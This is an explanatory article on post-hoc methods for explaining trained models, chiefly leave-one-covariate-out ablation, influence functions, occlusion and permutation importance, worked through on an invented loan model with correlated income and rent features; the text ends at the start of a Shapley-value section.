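# Four ways to explain a trained model: ablation, sensitivity analysis, optimisation and counterfactual search

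## What it means to explain a trained model, and four ways of doing it

Explaining a trained machine-learning model means saying why it produces the outputs it does. The field that studies this is called explainable AI or interpretability. It began in the 1980s and revived as engineers came to rely on models too large for anyone to read; a single prediction by a neural network can involve millions of multiplications. Someone who is refused a bank loan may want to know whether the decision rested on valid grounds or on a proxy for skin colour, an example Speith (2022) uses to motivate the field in *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. Engineers want explanations to help them find a model's faults before they do harm.

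One such fault appears in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a conference tutorial by Kim and Doshi-Velez (2017). A health-care project built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and the models learned that asthma lowered the risk. Doctors consider pneumonia patients with asthma to be in particular danger and treat them aggressively, which would explain why those patients did well in the records. A hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to admit could have sent home people who badly needed care. The models had correctly picked up a real pattern in the data. An explanation could have revealed the rule, but recognising it as a bad guide to admissions took medical knowledge. An explanation primarily describes the model, and it describes the world only to the extent that the model represents the world correctly.

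An explanation does not have to cover everything a model does. In *Interpretability*, a tutorial for a machine-learning summer school, Kim (2021) describes the aim as knowing enough for the task at hand, and adds that helping people distrust a model often matters more than helping them trust it.

### The model as a fixed function

Before training, a model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers choose a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers on a set of training examples, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. When training stops, the parameters no longer change, so the trained model is a fixed function. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) write the function's input as a list of features, x = (x1, x2, …, xd),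 and its output as f(x). A feature is one unit of the input that an explanation deals with, such as a column in a table of loan applicants, a pixel or region of an image, or a word or fragment of a word in a text.

"Output" can mean several things. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

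f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b

They read this raw score as evidence for or against a class. A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))), can turn the score into a probability between 0 and 1, or a threshold can turn it into a yes or a no. Letzgus and colleagues find it convenient to explain the score. The choice matters because a feature that adds one point to the score can change the probability a lot or very little, depending on the starting score. Raising the score from 0 to 1 lifts the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 6 to 7 lifts the probability from about 0.998 to 0.999. Researchers can also explain the loss if they want to know how a feature affects the model's accuracy rather than a particular output.

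A post-hoc explanation is an account, computed after training, of the behaviour of a model that was not designed to be explainable. The alternative is to build a model simple enough to read, such as a short decision tree. Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) point out in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability* that such a model is its own explanation, and that one can argue for such models as the moral gold standard where the stakes are high. They add that readable models do not always suffice, because neural networks outperform other models by a wide margin in computer vision, and a large company may have to work with a model it already has. A post-hoc explanation is separate from the model, so it can describe the model incorrectly. Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean how well an explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of how convincing it looks.

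Explanations also differ in scope. *Methods Overview* (Molnar, 2025), a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, separates local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. The refused applicant wants a local explanation. A global one is more useful to a regulator who suspects a bank of discrimination, because a single refusal reveals little about how the bank treats a whole group.

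Many post-hoc methods produce attributions, which are numbers representing how much each feature contributed to the output. Zhang and colleagues also use the term for the contributions of individual training examples and of components, the parts inside a network such as neurons.

An attribution compares a feature's value with a baseline, a reference value that stands for the feature being absent or neutral. If a bank employee tells an applicant that a low income lowered their score by two points, the employee means compared with some other income, which somebody has to choose. Letzgus and colleagues mention the origin, where every feature is zero, and a point close to the input where the score is exactly zero. For the linear classifier, they define the attribution of feature i as wi·(xi − x̃i), where x̃i is the baseline value of that feature. A different baseline may give different attributions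 for the same model.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

An invented loan model makes it possible to compare methods with pencil and paper. A bank records three features for each applicant and rescales them so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. A value of −1 then means one standard deviation below the average applicant. It may help to think of x1 as income, x2 as monthly rent and x3 as the length of the applicant's record with the bank. Income and rent go together, with a correlation of 0.9. The third feature is independent of the other two. How much an applicant repays, on a scale centred on 0, follows the rule

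repayment = 2·x1 + x3 + noise,

where the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is unrelated to any of the features.

The bank trains a model on past loans to predict repayment, and training goes perfectly. The model has learned

score = 2·x1 + x3.

The model's predictions differ from the true values only by the noise, so the average squared error is 1, and no model with these three features could do better. The weight on x2 is zero. The bank refuses every applicant whose score is below 0.

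Rent is informative even though its weight is zero. Repayment has a variance of 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, and its covariance with rent (x2) is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the correlation between the two is 1.8/√6, or about 0.73. The correlation between repayment and length of record (x3) is only 1/√6, or about 0.41. An analyst with only the bank's records would find that rent predicts repayment better than length of record does, yet the model gives weight to length of record and none to rent. Rent predicts repayment because it is correlated with income, and it adds no information once the model has income.

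The applicant has the features (−1, −0.9, 0.5), meaning a low income, a low rent and a somewhat longer record than average. The score is 2 × (−1) + 0.5 = −1.5, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant's rent is typical for their income, because with a correlation of 0.9, the best linear guess at the rent of someone whose income is −1 is −0.9. An applicant who is average in every respect, at (0, 0, 0), scores 0 and just gets the loan, which makes them a natural baseline, though not the only possible one.

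We can understand a two-term formula without a post-hoc method, so the example lets us check whatever a method reports about the model against the formula. Real models seldom allow this check, and even a linear model can be hard to understand. Kim's example is a linear model with hundreds of features, each with its own decimal weight, which a person can inspect in full without understanding it at all.

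### Four questions about one refusal

"Why did this applicant not get the loan?" can mean several things, and different methods suit different meanings. Kim's tutorial groups the main methods for explaining already trained models into families. Four of these families appear below, each with the question it would answer about the loan model.

| Family | Question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
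| Ablation | What would change if the bank had trained the model without this feature? | A change in loss or in output for each feature |
| Sensitivity analysis | How much does the score change when this feature changes by a very small amount? | A rate of change for each feature |
| Optimisation | Which part of the applicant's record is enough to carry the refusal? | A mask: a weight, usually between 0 and 1, for how much of each feature to keep |
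| Counterfactual search | What is the most similar record that would get the loan? | Another record |

Kim defines importance separately for each family. For ablation, which can remove training examples as well as features, importance is how the model's predictions would change if someone modified a training input. For sensitivity analysis, it is how they would change if a feature moved by an infinitesimal amount. For optimisation, Kim says only that importance is "the loss function of choice". This loss is an objective that the analyst writes to find the explanation, not the loss that trained the model. The analyst therefore decides what importance means, and the search maximises it.

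Counterfactual search fits the pattern less well. Kim defines what the search should find, an input as similar as possible to the original but with a different prediction, and does not define importance. That seems right, because the search returns an input and not a ranking of features. Readers must compare the two inputs to see which features changed, and a feature that did not change may still have strongly affected the original score.

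Kim's list has a fifth entry, game-theoretic methods based on the Shapley value, which averages a feature's contribution across all combinations of the other features.

Molnar also observes that each method of ranking features globally has its own definition of importance. Two methods can therefore rank the loan model's features differently even when both calculations are correct, and Kim warns after the list that the definitions can lead to different answers. A report that calls a feature "important" without naming the method is therefore incomplete.

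### Other ways of sorting the methods

The four families are a teaching scheme, and Kim has divided the methods differently at other times. In the 2017 tutorial, the methods for finished models were sensitivity analysis, the inspection of a network's hidden layers, and mimic models, which are simple models trained to imitate a complicated one. By 2021 the mimic models had moved to the part of the tutorial about building readable models. Influence functions, which estimate without retraining how a prediction would change if a training example were different, came under sensitivity analysis in 2017 and under ablation in 2021, with the label "smarter ablation". Both places are defensible, since an influence function uses derivatives, as sensitivity analysis does, to approximate the result of an ablation. The 2017 slides describe their categories as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive.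 The 2021 article by Kim and Doshi-Velez divides post-hoc methods into visualisation, classic statistical methods and algorithmic methods.

Speith compared eleven papers from the wider literature that sort explanation methods, and found that they agree on only a few broad distinctions, such as local against global. Counterfactual explanations count as local explanations in one paper and as explanations by example in another. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up rates of change along a path from a baseline to the input, counts as gradient-based in one paper and as a perturbation method in another. Speith concludes that a single scheme may not be enough, and that the right one depends on the reader: people who develop new methods are best served by grouping methods by how they work, while people who must pick one for an application are best served by grouping them by what they deliver.

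Letzgus and colleagues group methods by how they work. Their groups are feature removal, gradient-based methods and backward propagation, which distributes a neural network's output back through its layers to the input features. They cover only local attributions, a narrower subject than Kim's. They place Shapley values under feature removal, mention optimisation in one sentence under "other methods", and treat counterfactuals as a different form of explanation. Their grouping is useful for running the methods, because it shows which ones need only the model's outputs and which need its gradients or internal structure. Kim's families, each of which addresses a different question, are more useful for understanding what the numbers in a finished explanation mean.

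The two schemes also remove features differently. Letzgus and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and replace a feature's value with zero or another reference value. Ablation in Kim's sense means training a new model without the feature. For the loan applicant, the first procedure still uses score = 2·x1 + x3, while the second produces a new formula whose weights on the remaining features may differ.

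## Ablation: retraining the model without a feature

The direct way to ablate a feature is to delete it from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much worse it predicts. In *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2016) extended this idea from classical regression to any learning algorithm. They called it leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO), "covariate" being the statistical term for a feature.

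### The procedure

1. Divide the data into a training set and a held-out set, and choose a loss. Keep both choices fixed from here on.
2. Train the model on all the features and record its average loss on the held-out set.
3. Delete the column for feature j from both sets.
4. Train a new model on the remaining columns, with the same algorithm and the same settings.
5. Record the new model's average held-out loss and subtract the loss from step 2.
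6. Repeat the training in steps 2 and 4 with several random seeds, and average the results.

The analyst then restores the column and goes on to the next feature. The quantity that this procedure estimates is

LOCO(j) = E[L(y, f₋ⱼ(x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))],

where f is the full model, f₋ⱼ is the model trained without feature j, L is the loss and E is an average over new cases. A large value means that predictions suffer when the feature is missing. The value can be negative if the learning algorithm does better without the feature. Molnar (2025), in *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, found this for a column marking public holidays in a model of bicycle rentals.

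Most algorithms have settings that engineers tune before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. Step 4 keeps these settings the same, but the best values may change when a feature is removed, so engineers could instead tune them again. Molnar points out that keeping the old values takes less computation than tuning again for every feature, and probably keeps the new models closer to the original. Tuning again reveals more about how the features relate to the outcome.

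### The loan model retrained

If the features and the noise follow normal distributions, we can work out the answer for the loan model exactly. The best guess at an applicant's income from their rent is 0.9·x2, and the part of income that rent cannot predict has variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A model trained without income replaces income with this guess, so 2·x1 + x3 becomes 1.8·x2 + x3. Its extra error is twice the unpredictable part of income, so the variance of that error is 4 × 0.19 = 0.76.

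| Features dropped | Retrained model | Average squared error | Increase in error | Score of the refused applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2·x1 + x3 | 1 | – | −1.5 |
| Income (x1) | 1.8·x2 + x3 | 1.76 | 0.76 | −1.12 |
| Rent (x2) | 2·x1 + x3 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Length of record (x3) | 2·x1 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| Income and rent | x3 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

Length of record ranks as more important than income, although the original model gives income twice the weight, because rent can replace most of the information in income but no other feature can replace length of record. Dropping income and rent together worsens performance by 4, while dropping income alone worsens it by 0.76 and dropping rent alone has no effect.

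The last column shows the result for the refused applicant. A bank that had never recorded incomes would still have refused the loan, as would one that had never recorded rents, but a bank that had recorded neither would have granted it.

### A description of the data and the learning algorithm

The low figure for income depends on its correlation with rent, although the bank's model is 2·x1 + x3 whatever that correlation is. For a correlation of ρ, dropping income and retraining raises the error by 4·(1 − ρ²). This is 4 when income and rent are uncorrelated, 3 at a correlation of 0.5, 0.76 at 0.9 and 0.08 at 0.99. At a correlation of exactly 1, dropping either feature alone adds no error, however well the two predict. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes this of perfectly correlated variables in general.

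Molnar produced this effect on purpose by adding an exact copy of the temperature column to the bicycle data, where temperature was among the most important features. Molnar then trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on the enlarged table. The importance of both temperature columns fell almost to zero. The forest still relied on temperature, but removing either column had little effect as long as the other remained.

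In a more extreme case, suppose a clerk at the bank overwrites the trained model with 1.8·x2 + x3. Every decision now depends on rent, and none depends on income. The error of this model is 1.76. Training without rent gives 2·x1 + x3, with an error of 1, so the importance of rent is 1 − 1.76 = −0.76. Rent receives a negative score even though the deployed model relies heavily on it, because the retrained model doesn't contain the clerk's mistake.

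Molnar concludes that retraining shifts the interpretation from a single model to the learning algorithm and is unsuitable for auditing a particular model. That seems right. An auditor who wants to know whether the bank's current model uses rent should leave the model as it is. Retraining suits a bank that is deciding which data to collect, or a scientist who cares more about the phenomenon than the model. Some benchmarks also remove features and retrain, but to test other explanation methods.

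### Confidence intervals

A held-out set is a sample, so a measured importance has a margin of error. Lei and colleagues split the data in half and train both models on the first half. For each case in the second half, they compute how much larger the error is without feature j. If these differences have mean m and standard deviation s over k cases, an approximate 95% confidence interval is m ± 1.96·s/√k. With 1,000 held-out applicants and squared error, the standard error for income would be about 0.065 and the interval would run from roughly 0.63 to 0.89.

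Lei and colleagues use absolute error. They suggest the median difference as a steadier alternative to the mean, and standard rank tests to compute its interval. An analyst who tests several features should make each test stricter, because among many useless features, at least one is likely to look useful by chance. Lei and colleagues tried the method on simulated data with 200 cases and 500 features, only 5 of which mattered. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many weights to zero, kept the 5 real features and 12 irrelevant ones. When they retrained without each of these in turn, the intervals for the 5 real features were well above zero and those for the other 12 were around zero.

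Lei and colleagues also give a local version for single predictions. A refused applicant never gets to repay, so the error for that applicant is unknown. They therefore build a range that contains the true outcome with, for example, 90% probability, and compute how much removing the feature would change the error for each outcome in that range. For the loan applicant, the scores with and without income are −1.5 and −1.12, so the absolute error can rise or fall by at most 0.38. The range includes outcomes on both sides of these scores, so the interval is −0.38 to 0.38. This interval gives no reason to think that income improves the prediction for this person. The 90% probability holds on average over applicants and may not hold for a particular one.

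These intervals apply only to the two models the analyst trained. *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2020) defines importance in a way that does not depend on any algorithm, as the predictiveness that the best possible predictor loses when it can no longer use the chosen features. Predictiveness can be, for example, classification accuracy or R², the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. On the R² scale, the loan results become 0.76/6 ≈ 0.13 for income, 0.17 for length of record and 0.67 for income and rent together. Importance defined this way is never negative, because extra information cannot make the best possible predictor worse.

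Nobody has the best possible predictor, so Williamson and colleagues use trained models in its place. Near an optimum, a small error in a model changes its predictiveness only by about the square of that error, so the effect on the interval becomes negligible if the models improve fast enough with more data. For flexible algorithms, the researchers recommend cross-fitting, which holds out each part of the data in turn and trains the models on the rest.

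The method fails for features with no importance, which are often the ones an analyst wants to identify. The ideal loan models with and without rent are identical, so every difference is exactly zero and so is the standard deviation. Real training leaves small differences, but the estimate and its standard error shrink towards zero together, and their ratio need not follow the normal curve that the test assumes. Williamson and colleagues restore a valid test by measuring the two losses on separate parts of the data, but this makes the estimate less precise. Dividing the 1,000 held-out applicants into two groups of 500 doubles the standard error for income from 0.065 to about 0.13. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) describes the resulting loss of power (the ability to detect features that matter) as substantial. With a large enough sample, though, even trivial features become statistically significant,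 so Williamson and colleagues suggest testing whether importance exceeds a chosen threshold instead of zero.

### How correlation shrinks the result

Bladen, Cutler and Wisler (2025), in *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures*, studied the effect of correlated features, or collinearity, in linear regression with any number of features. In their setup all pairs of features are equally correlated, and a number Δ between 0 and 1 controls how strongly. Δ is not itself the correlation; with two features, a correlation of 0.9 corresponds to a Δ of about 0.63. They take the square root of the increase in squared error, which puts importance on the same scale as the weights, and obtain

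LOCO = β·(1 − Δ)·√(1 + c),

where β is the feature's weight and c is the fraction of it that each remaining feature absorbs on retraining. Since the square root stays fairly close to 1 when there are many features, importance falls almost in a straight line as Δ rises. Permutation importance, which shuffles a feature's values and does not retrain, depends only on the weight and on the feature's variance.

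Bladen and colleagues present their formula for c as a conjecture that fits their simulations, but it can be derived. If there are p features, each with variance v, and every pair of features has covariance a, then least squares predicts the missing feature by giving each of the others the weight a/(v + (p − 2)·a). Substituting the paper's values of v and a gives the formula for c.

Their simulations used 3 to 12 features and 20 to 2,000 cases, with 100 repetitions of each combination. For linear regression, the measured importances closely matched the theory, except that LOCO was higher when samples were small and had many features. Random forests followed the same trend less exactly, with LOCO tending to fall below the theory when correlation was weak and above it when correlation was strong. The data were linear in both cases, so the simulations provide little evidence about features that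 are related in more complicated ways.

The shrinkage follows from the definition, and it is useful to an analyst who wants to know whether a feature adds information. That analyst could also use the generalised covariance measure (GCM), which requires training two models. The first predicts feature j from the other features, and the second predicts the outcome from those same features. The GCM is the product of the two models' prediction errors, averaged over all cases. If the part of income that rent and length of record cannot predict covaries with the part of repayment that they cannot predict, income adds information. For the loan features, the GCM is 2 × 0.19 = 0.38 for income, 0 for rent and 1 for length of record.

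Zheng and Raskutti (2025), in *Comparing Model-agnostic Feature Selection Methods through Relative Efficiency*, compared LOCO and GCM by the size of their random error relative to the value they estimate. They proved that GCM is more efficient in every linear model, however correlated the features are. In their two-feature example, GCM is more efficient by a factor of between 1 and 4, which grows with the noise. For income in the loan model, their formulas imply that LOCO would need about 2.2 times as many applicants as GCM for the same relative precision. The formulas also show why LOCO, unlike GCM, has trouble with useless features. As a feature's weight goes to zero, LOCO's variance also goes to zero, while GCM's stays positive.

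For non-linear models, the advantage holds only under certain conditions. If the outcome is x² plus noise and x is symmetric around zero, high outcomes go with both high and low values of x, so the products cancel and GCM is zero. LOCO does detect such a feature. In simulations with 1,000 cases and 20 features, of which 8 mattered, GCM detected small linear effects well but did not detect a squared term or a cosine, as the theory predicts. None of the methods worked well on a model full of interactions between features. With gradient-boosted trees as the learning algorithm, a model of Boston house prices built from the features GCM selected had a test error of 15.5, against 18.7 for LOCO. The gap was much smaller on wine data, at 0.438 against 0.451.

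### Random seeds, groups and cost

Many algorithms start from random values, so two training runs on the same data give different models. An mlr-org tutorial for the R package xplainfi shows how much this can matter. Each of its 2,000 cases follows the rule y = 2·x1·x2 + x3 + noise and includes two further features unrelated to y. With a perfect learner, x1 and x2 would each have an importance of 4, x3 an importance of 1 and the two unrelated features 0.

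The tutorial trained a small neural network once on all the features and 30 times without each one. Across the 30 runs, the importance of one useless feature ranged from −1.32 to 0.82, and that of x3 from −0.36 to 1.86. Even when averaged, the useless feature's importance was −0.77, because every comparison used the same full network, which had trained badly. Its error was 1.64, when the noise alone would account for 0.25. With three splits of the data and ten retrainings for each, the two useless features had importances of 0.24 and 0.35, and x3 had 1.31. It is therefore worth repeating the training of the full model as well as the reduced ones. *xplainfi* (2026), the paper on the package, also recommends several refits for algorithms with random elements.

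In the same data, adding up individual scores overstates the features' joint importance, whereas in the loan model it understates it. Removing either x1 or x2 destroys the product x1·x2, so each feature has an ideal importance of 4. Their joint importance is also 4, half the sum. For income and rent, the joint importance is far more than the sum, because each can stand in for the other. To measure a group's importance, the analyst therefore has to remove the whole group and retrain. This is natural for columns that encode one fact, such as a set of yes-or-no columns for a person's region, and Molnar suggests it for strongly correlated features. Molnar also warns against deleting several features at once because each scored zero. Doing that with the two temperature columns would remove all the temperature information.

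With 50 features and 10 seeds, the procedure requires 510 training runs, and testing every possible group of features is infeasible. Zheng and Raskutti's Lazy-VI saves time by estimating the retrained model for neural networks. It replaces a feature with its average value and then adjusts the trained parameters. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, which reduces retraining to a single regression. In one of their simulations, LOCO took 230 seconds, GCM 219 and Lazy-VI 44, with similar results for LOCO and Lazy-VI. The approximation requires gradients, so it does not work for random forests.

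Another way is to train an ensemble of many small models, each on a random subset of the cases and features. Averaging only the members trained without feature j then gives a model without that feature, with no further training. Gan and colleagues introduced this approach, and *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (2026) builds on it and reports that it works especially well with correlated features. The approach helps only if the ensemble is the model one wants to study.

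Other methods can estimate the same quantity without retraining. *A principled framework for comparing Variable Importance* (Reyero Lobo, 2025) shows that under squared error LOCO estimates the total Sobol index, which for the loan model is the variance in repayment that only the removed feature can explain. Replacing the feature with values that are plausible given the other features can also estimate this index. On a bicycle-rental dataset, Reyero Lobo found that refitting had poorer statistical properties than these alternatives.

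### Removing training examples

An analyst can also delete rows of the training table instead of columns. Retraining without one past loan and comparing the applicant's new score with the old one shows how much that loan contributed to the refusal. This takes much more computation, because a dataset usually has far more rows than columns, and the effect of removing one row is often smaller than the difference in scores between two random seeds.

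Influence functions avoid the retraining. The idea is to reduce the weight of one training example slightly, work out how the best parameters would move, and extend that movement in a straight line until the weight reaches zero. For a model trained on n examples, the estimated change in the output for an input x when example i disappears is

(1/n) · ∇f(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ.

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i and describes how that example pulls on the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss and measures how strongly the other data counteract that pull. ∇f(x) converts the resulting change in the parameters into a change in the output.

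In linear regression, the exact effect of deleting an example is the influence-function estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the example determines its own prediction. With 1,000 loans and three weights, the average leverage is 0.003, so the estimate for a typical loan is nearly exact. The estimate is least accurate for high-leverage examples, which can change the model most. For an unusual loan with a leverage of 0.5, it is only half the true effect.

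Adding up estimates for a group is riskier. Suppose two identical loans each have a leverage of 0.25 and an estimated effect of 1. Deleting one changes the output by 1.33, but deleting both changes it by 4, twice the sum of the estimates. When only one is deleted, the remaining copy largely makes up for its absence, as rent does for income.

The formula has further problems with neural networks. It assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that retraining would lead to a nearby minimum, but engineers often stop training earlier, and retraining with a different seed can lead to very different parameters. H also has a row and a column for every parameter, so it has to be approximated for large networks. Dai and Gifford (2024) note in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* that researchers sometimes dispute what such estimates mean.

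Dai and Gifford avoid both retraining and influence functions by preparing for removal before training. They train an ensemble of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Each model trains on a different but overlapping part of the data, and they average the models' outputs. To remove an image's influence, they switch off every model that trained on it. If every image is used to train the same number of models, and no two images are used to train exactly the same ones, at least one model trained on each other image remains. An ensemble of 22 models is enough for 705,432 images, because that is how many ways there are to choose 11 models out of 22.

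To compare this with real retraining, they trained 385 models: one on a set of 384 small images, and one with each image left out in turn. They kept the starting parameters and data order the same and replaced each missing image with a black one, so that chance differences would not hide the effect. For each of 1,024 generated images, they checked whether the eight most influential training images included any of the eight that looked most similar to it. This happened 272 times with the ensemble and 283 times with retraining, against 159 expected by chance. These close figures are indirect evidence, because two methods can agree with visual similarity equally often and still rank different images as most influential. A faster approximation of the ensemble method found a match 838 times, which shows that agreeing more often with visual similarity does not mean matching retraining more closely.

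As the training sets grew, each training image had less influence, and Dai and Gifford could not trace some generated images to any one source. Other training images presumably supplied much the same information. Dai and Gifford did not remove several sources at once, so these generated images may still depend on a group of sources, just as the loan refusal depends on income and rent together.

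## Removing a feature without retraining

Retraining is rarely practical for a large model. Training a language model can occupy thousands of chips for months, and an outside auditor may not have the training data, whereas running the finished model on one more input takes seconds. Analysts therefore usually keep the parameters fixed and hide or replace part of the input. (They can also switch off components inside a network, which a later section covers.)

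Removing a feature without retraining measures how much the existing model uses it, whereas retraining measures how much the task needs it. For the clerk's model, 1.8·x2 + x3, retraining gave rent a negative importance. If the bank instead keeps that model and shuffles the rents among the applicants, the average squared error rises from 1.76 to 8.24, so rent has an importance of 6.48. Income has an importance of 0 because the model ignores it.

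### Three choices

A fixed model usually needs a value for every feature, so the analyst has to replace the value of any feature they remove. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods by three choices: how to remove features, which model output to explain and how to summarise the results.

A feature's value can be replaced with a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's average, or with a random draw from the data. The draw can either ignore the other features or take them into account. Covert and colleagues count retraining as another way to remove a feature. They argue that some replacements leave part of the feature behind. For example, blurring a region of a photograph does not hide large objects such as mountains.

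The output can be the prediction for one input, the loss on that input or the average loss over a dataset. Of these, only a change in the prediction shows whether the applicant's income raised or lowered the score. Calculating the loss requires the true outcome.

An analyst can summarise the results by removing one feature at a time from the full input, or by adding one at a time to an empty input. Either way, the number of subsets to test equals the number of features. Other summaries use every possible subset, which means more than a billion subsets for 30 features.

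### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one feature or group of features with zero and measures the change in the prediction. For a photograph, the analyst typically moves a blank square across the image and records how far the score for "dog" falls at each position. The resulting map shows which regions the score depends on.

For the loan applicant at (−1, −0.9, 0.5), setting income to zero raises the score from −1.5 to 0.5, so income contributed −2. Rent contributed 0 and length of record contributed 0.5. Zero is a sensible replacement here only because the bank rescaled its data so that zero means average. In the original units, it would mean an applicant with no income. Replacing part of an image with a black square creates a similar problem, since the square itself can affect the model's output.

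### Permutation importance

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, but it works with any model. Dankers, Kronseder and Wagner, in *Introduction to Feature Importance*, give the steps:

1. Measure the model's average loss on a dataset.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the cases and leave everything else in place.
3. Measure the loss of the same model on the shuffled data.
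4. Take the difference between the two losses, or their ratio.

Shuffling a feature's values keeps their overall distribution but breaks their connection with the outcome and the other features. Analysts usually repeat the shuffle several times and average the results.

In the loan model, an applicant's own income and a randomly chosen one differ by an amount with variance 2. The model multiplies this difference by 2, so the squared error rises by 4 × 2 = 8. The same calculation gives 2 for length of record and 0 for rent. This reverses the order that retraining gives, because the fixed model cannot use rent to make up for a missing income. The scores are twice those from setting each feature to its average (4 and 1), because a random replacement adds its own variation.

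Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* shows how to put a confidence interval around such a score. With 1,000 applicants and an independent random replacement for each, the standard error for income is 0.4, so the 95% interval runs from about 7.2 to 8.8. The paper also gives an interval that treats the sample as fixed and covers only the randomness of the replacements.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) call this kind of importance "model reliance" in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. As a ratio of losses, the loan model's reliance is 9 for income, 3 for length of record and 1 for rent, where 1 means no reliance. They also consider how much reliance varies among models that predict about equally well. Among linear loan models with an error of at most 1.1, barely above the minimum of 1, the permutation importance of income ranges from about 3.5 to 14.3. A score of 8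 therefore describes the bank's model, and another good model could rely on income much less.

### The off-distribution objection

Shuffling creates implausible applicants. In the bank's data, fewer than one applicant in a thousand has an income and a rent that differ by more than 1.5, but after shuffling, 29% do. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019; later expanded with Zhou) mentions a dataset that records both gender and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how the learning algorithm extrapolates.

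The loan model extrapolates well because it is linear. Suppose it also subtracted 10 points whenever income and rent differed by more than 1.5. This rule would affect almost nobody and would raise the error only from 1 to 1.08, but the permutation importance of rent would rise from 0 to about 29.

Hooker and Mentch tested the effect on simulated data with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Those two and three independent features all had the same true weight. Random forests and neural networks still ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature whose weight was 20% larger. Linear models ranked all the features correctly, and so did the random forests and neural networks when no features were correlated.

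In a simpler simulation, the outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was correlated with x1 but irrelevant to the outcome. Where there were data, the forest's predictions followed x1. Where x1 was high and x2 low, or the reverse, there were almost no data, and each tree used an average from one end of the data or the other. The forest's predictions in those regions therefore changed with x2, which made x2 look important. Neural networks' predictions in the same regions instead varied widely from one trained network to another.

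In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a regression model of Boston house prices with interactions between features. Shuffling the feature ZN, which describes land zoning, raised the squared error by about 220. The prices have a variance of only 84, so predicting the average price for every house would have been far more accurate. A random forest trained on the same data showed much less distortion.

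### Plausible replacements

One remedy is to replace a feature with a value that is plausible given the other features. For the loan model, this means drawing a new income from the incomes of people who pay the same rent. These incomes have a variance of 0.19, so the difference between the old and new incomes has a variance of 0.38, and the squared error rises by 4 × 0.38 = 1.52.

| Procedure | Income | Rent | Length of record |
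|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Plausible replacement | 1.52 | 0 | 2 |
| Retraining | 0.76 | 0 | 1 |

The second row is exactly twice the third, and Hooker and Mentch prove that this relation holds approximately for linear models fitted by least squares. Conditional replacement therefore avoids strange inputs but largely answers the same question as retraining. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) criticises it for this reason, arguing that it can substantially underestimate the importance of correlated features.

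This can have serious consequences for an audit. If an auditor tests the clerk's model by replacing each rent with one that is plausible for the applicant's income, the new rents predict repayment exactly as well as the old ones, so the error stays at 1.76 and rent gets an importance of 0.

Conditional replacement also requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another. Borgonovo and colleagues tried two methods of generating plausible values, which should give similar results if the features follow the assumed distribution. For ZN, one method reduced the importance from 220 to 0.72 and the other only to 54.

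Dorador (2025), in *One Permutation Is All You Need*, rejects the objection to shuffling. Dorador argues that ignoring correlation is "not a bug, but a feature" when the aim is to describe one fitted model, because only a different model could use other features as substitutes. The clerk's model supports the argument, but that still leaves open how much weight to give a model's behaviour on inputs that never occur, as with the 10-point rule.

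Dorador's own proposal addresses a separate weakness, the randomness of shuffling. It uses a single fixed shuffle that sorts the values and moves each by half the length of the list, so that with 1,000 applicants the lowest income becomes the 501st lowest. In 48 simulated linear-regression settings, the resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.953 with the true importances, compared with 0.910 for ten random shuffles, and took about a quarter of the time. Some of the gain may come from another difference between the methods, since Dorador's scores measured changes in the predictions while the standard method measured changes in the error.

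These experiments provide little evidence about extrapolation. The models that supplied the true importances were all linear or logistic, and the correlations Dorador built into the features were at most 0.3. The fixed shuffle may produce stranger inputs than a random one. It swaps low incomes with high ones, which would change the correlation between income and rent from 0.9 to about −0.3, whereas a random shuffle would bring it to about 0.

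### Shapley values

Removing one feature at a time can also miss the effect of features that are each enough to produce the same output. Suppose a bank refuses anyone who has defaulted on either of two earlier loans, and an applicant has defaulted on both. Removing either default leaves the refusal in place, so each gets a score of 0. If the analyst instead starts from a clean record and adds either default alone, that default appears fully responsible.

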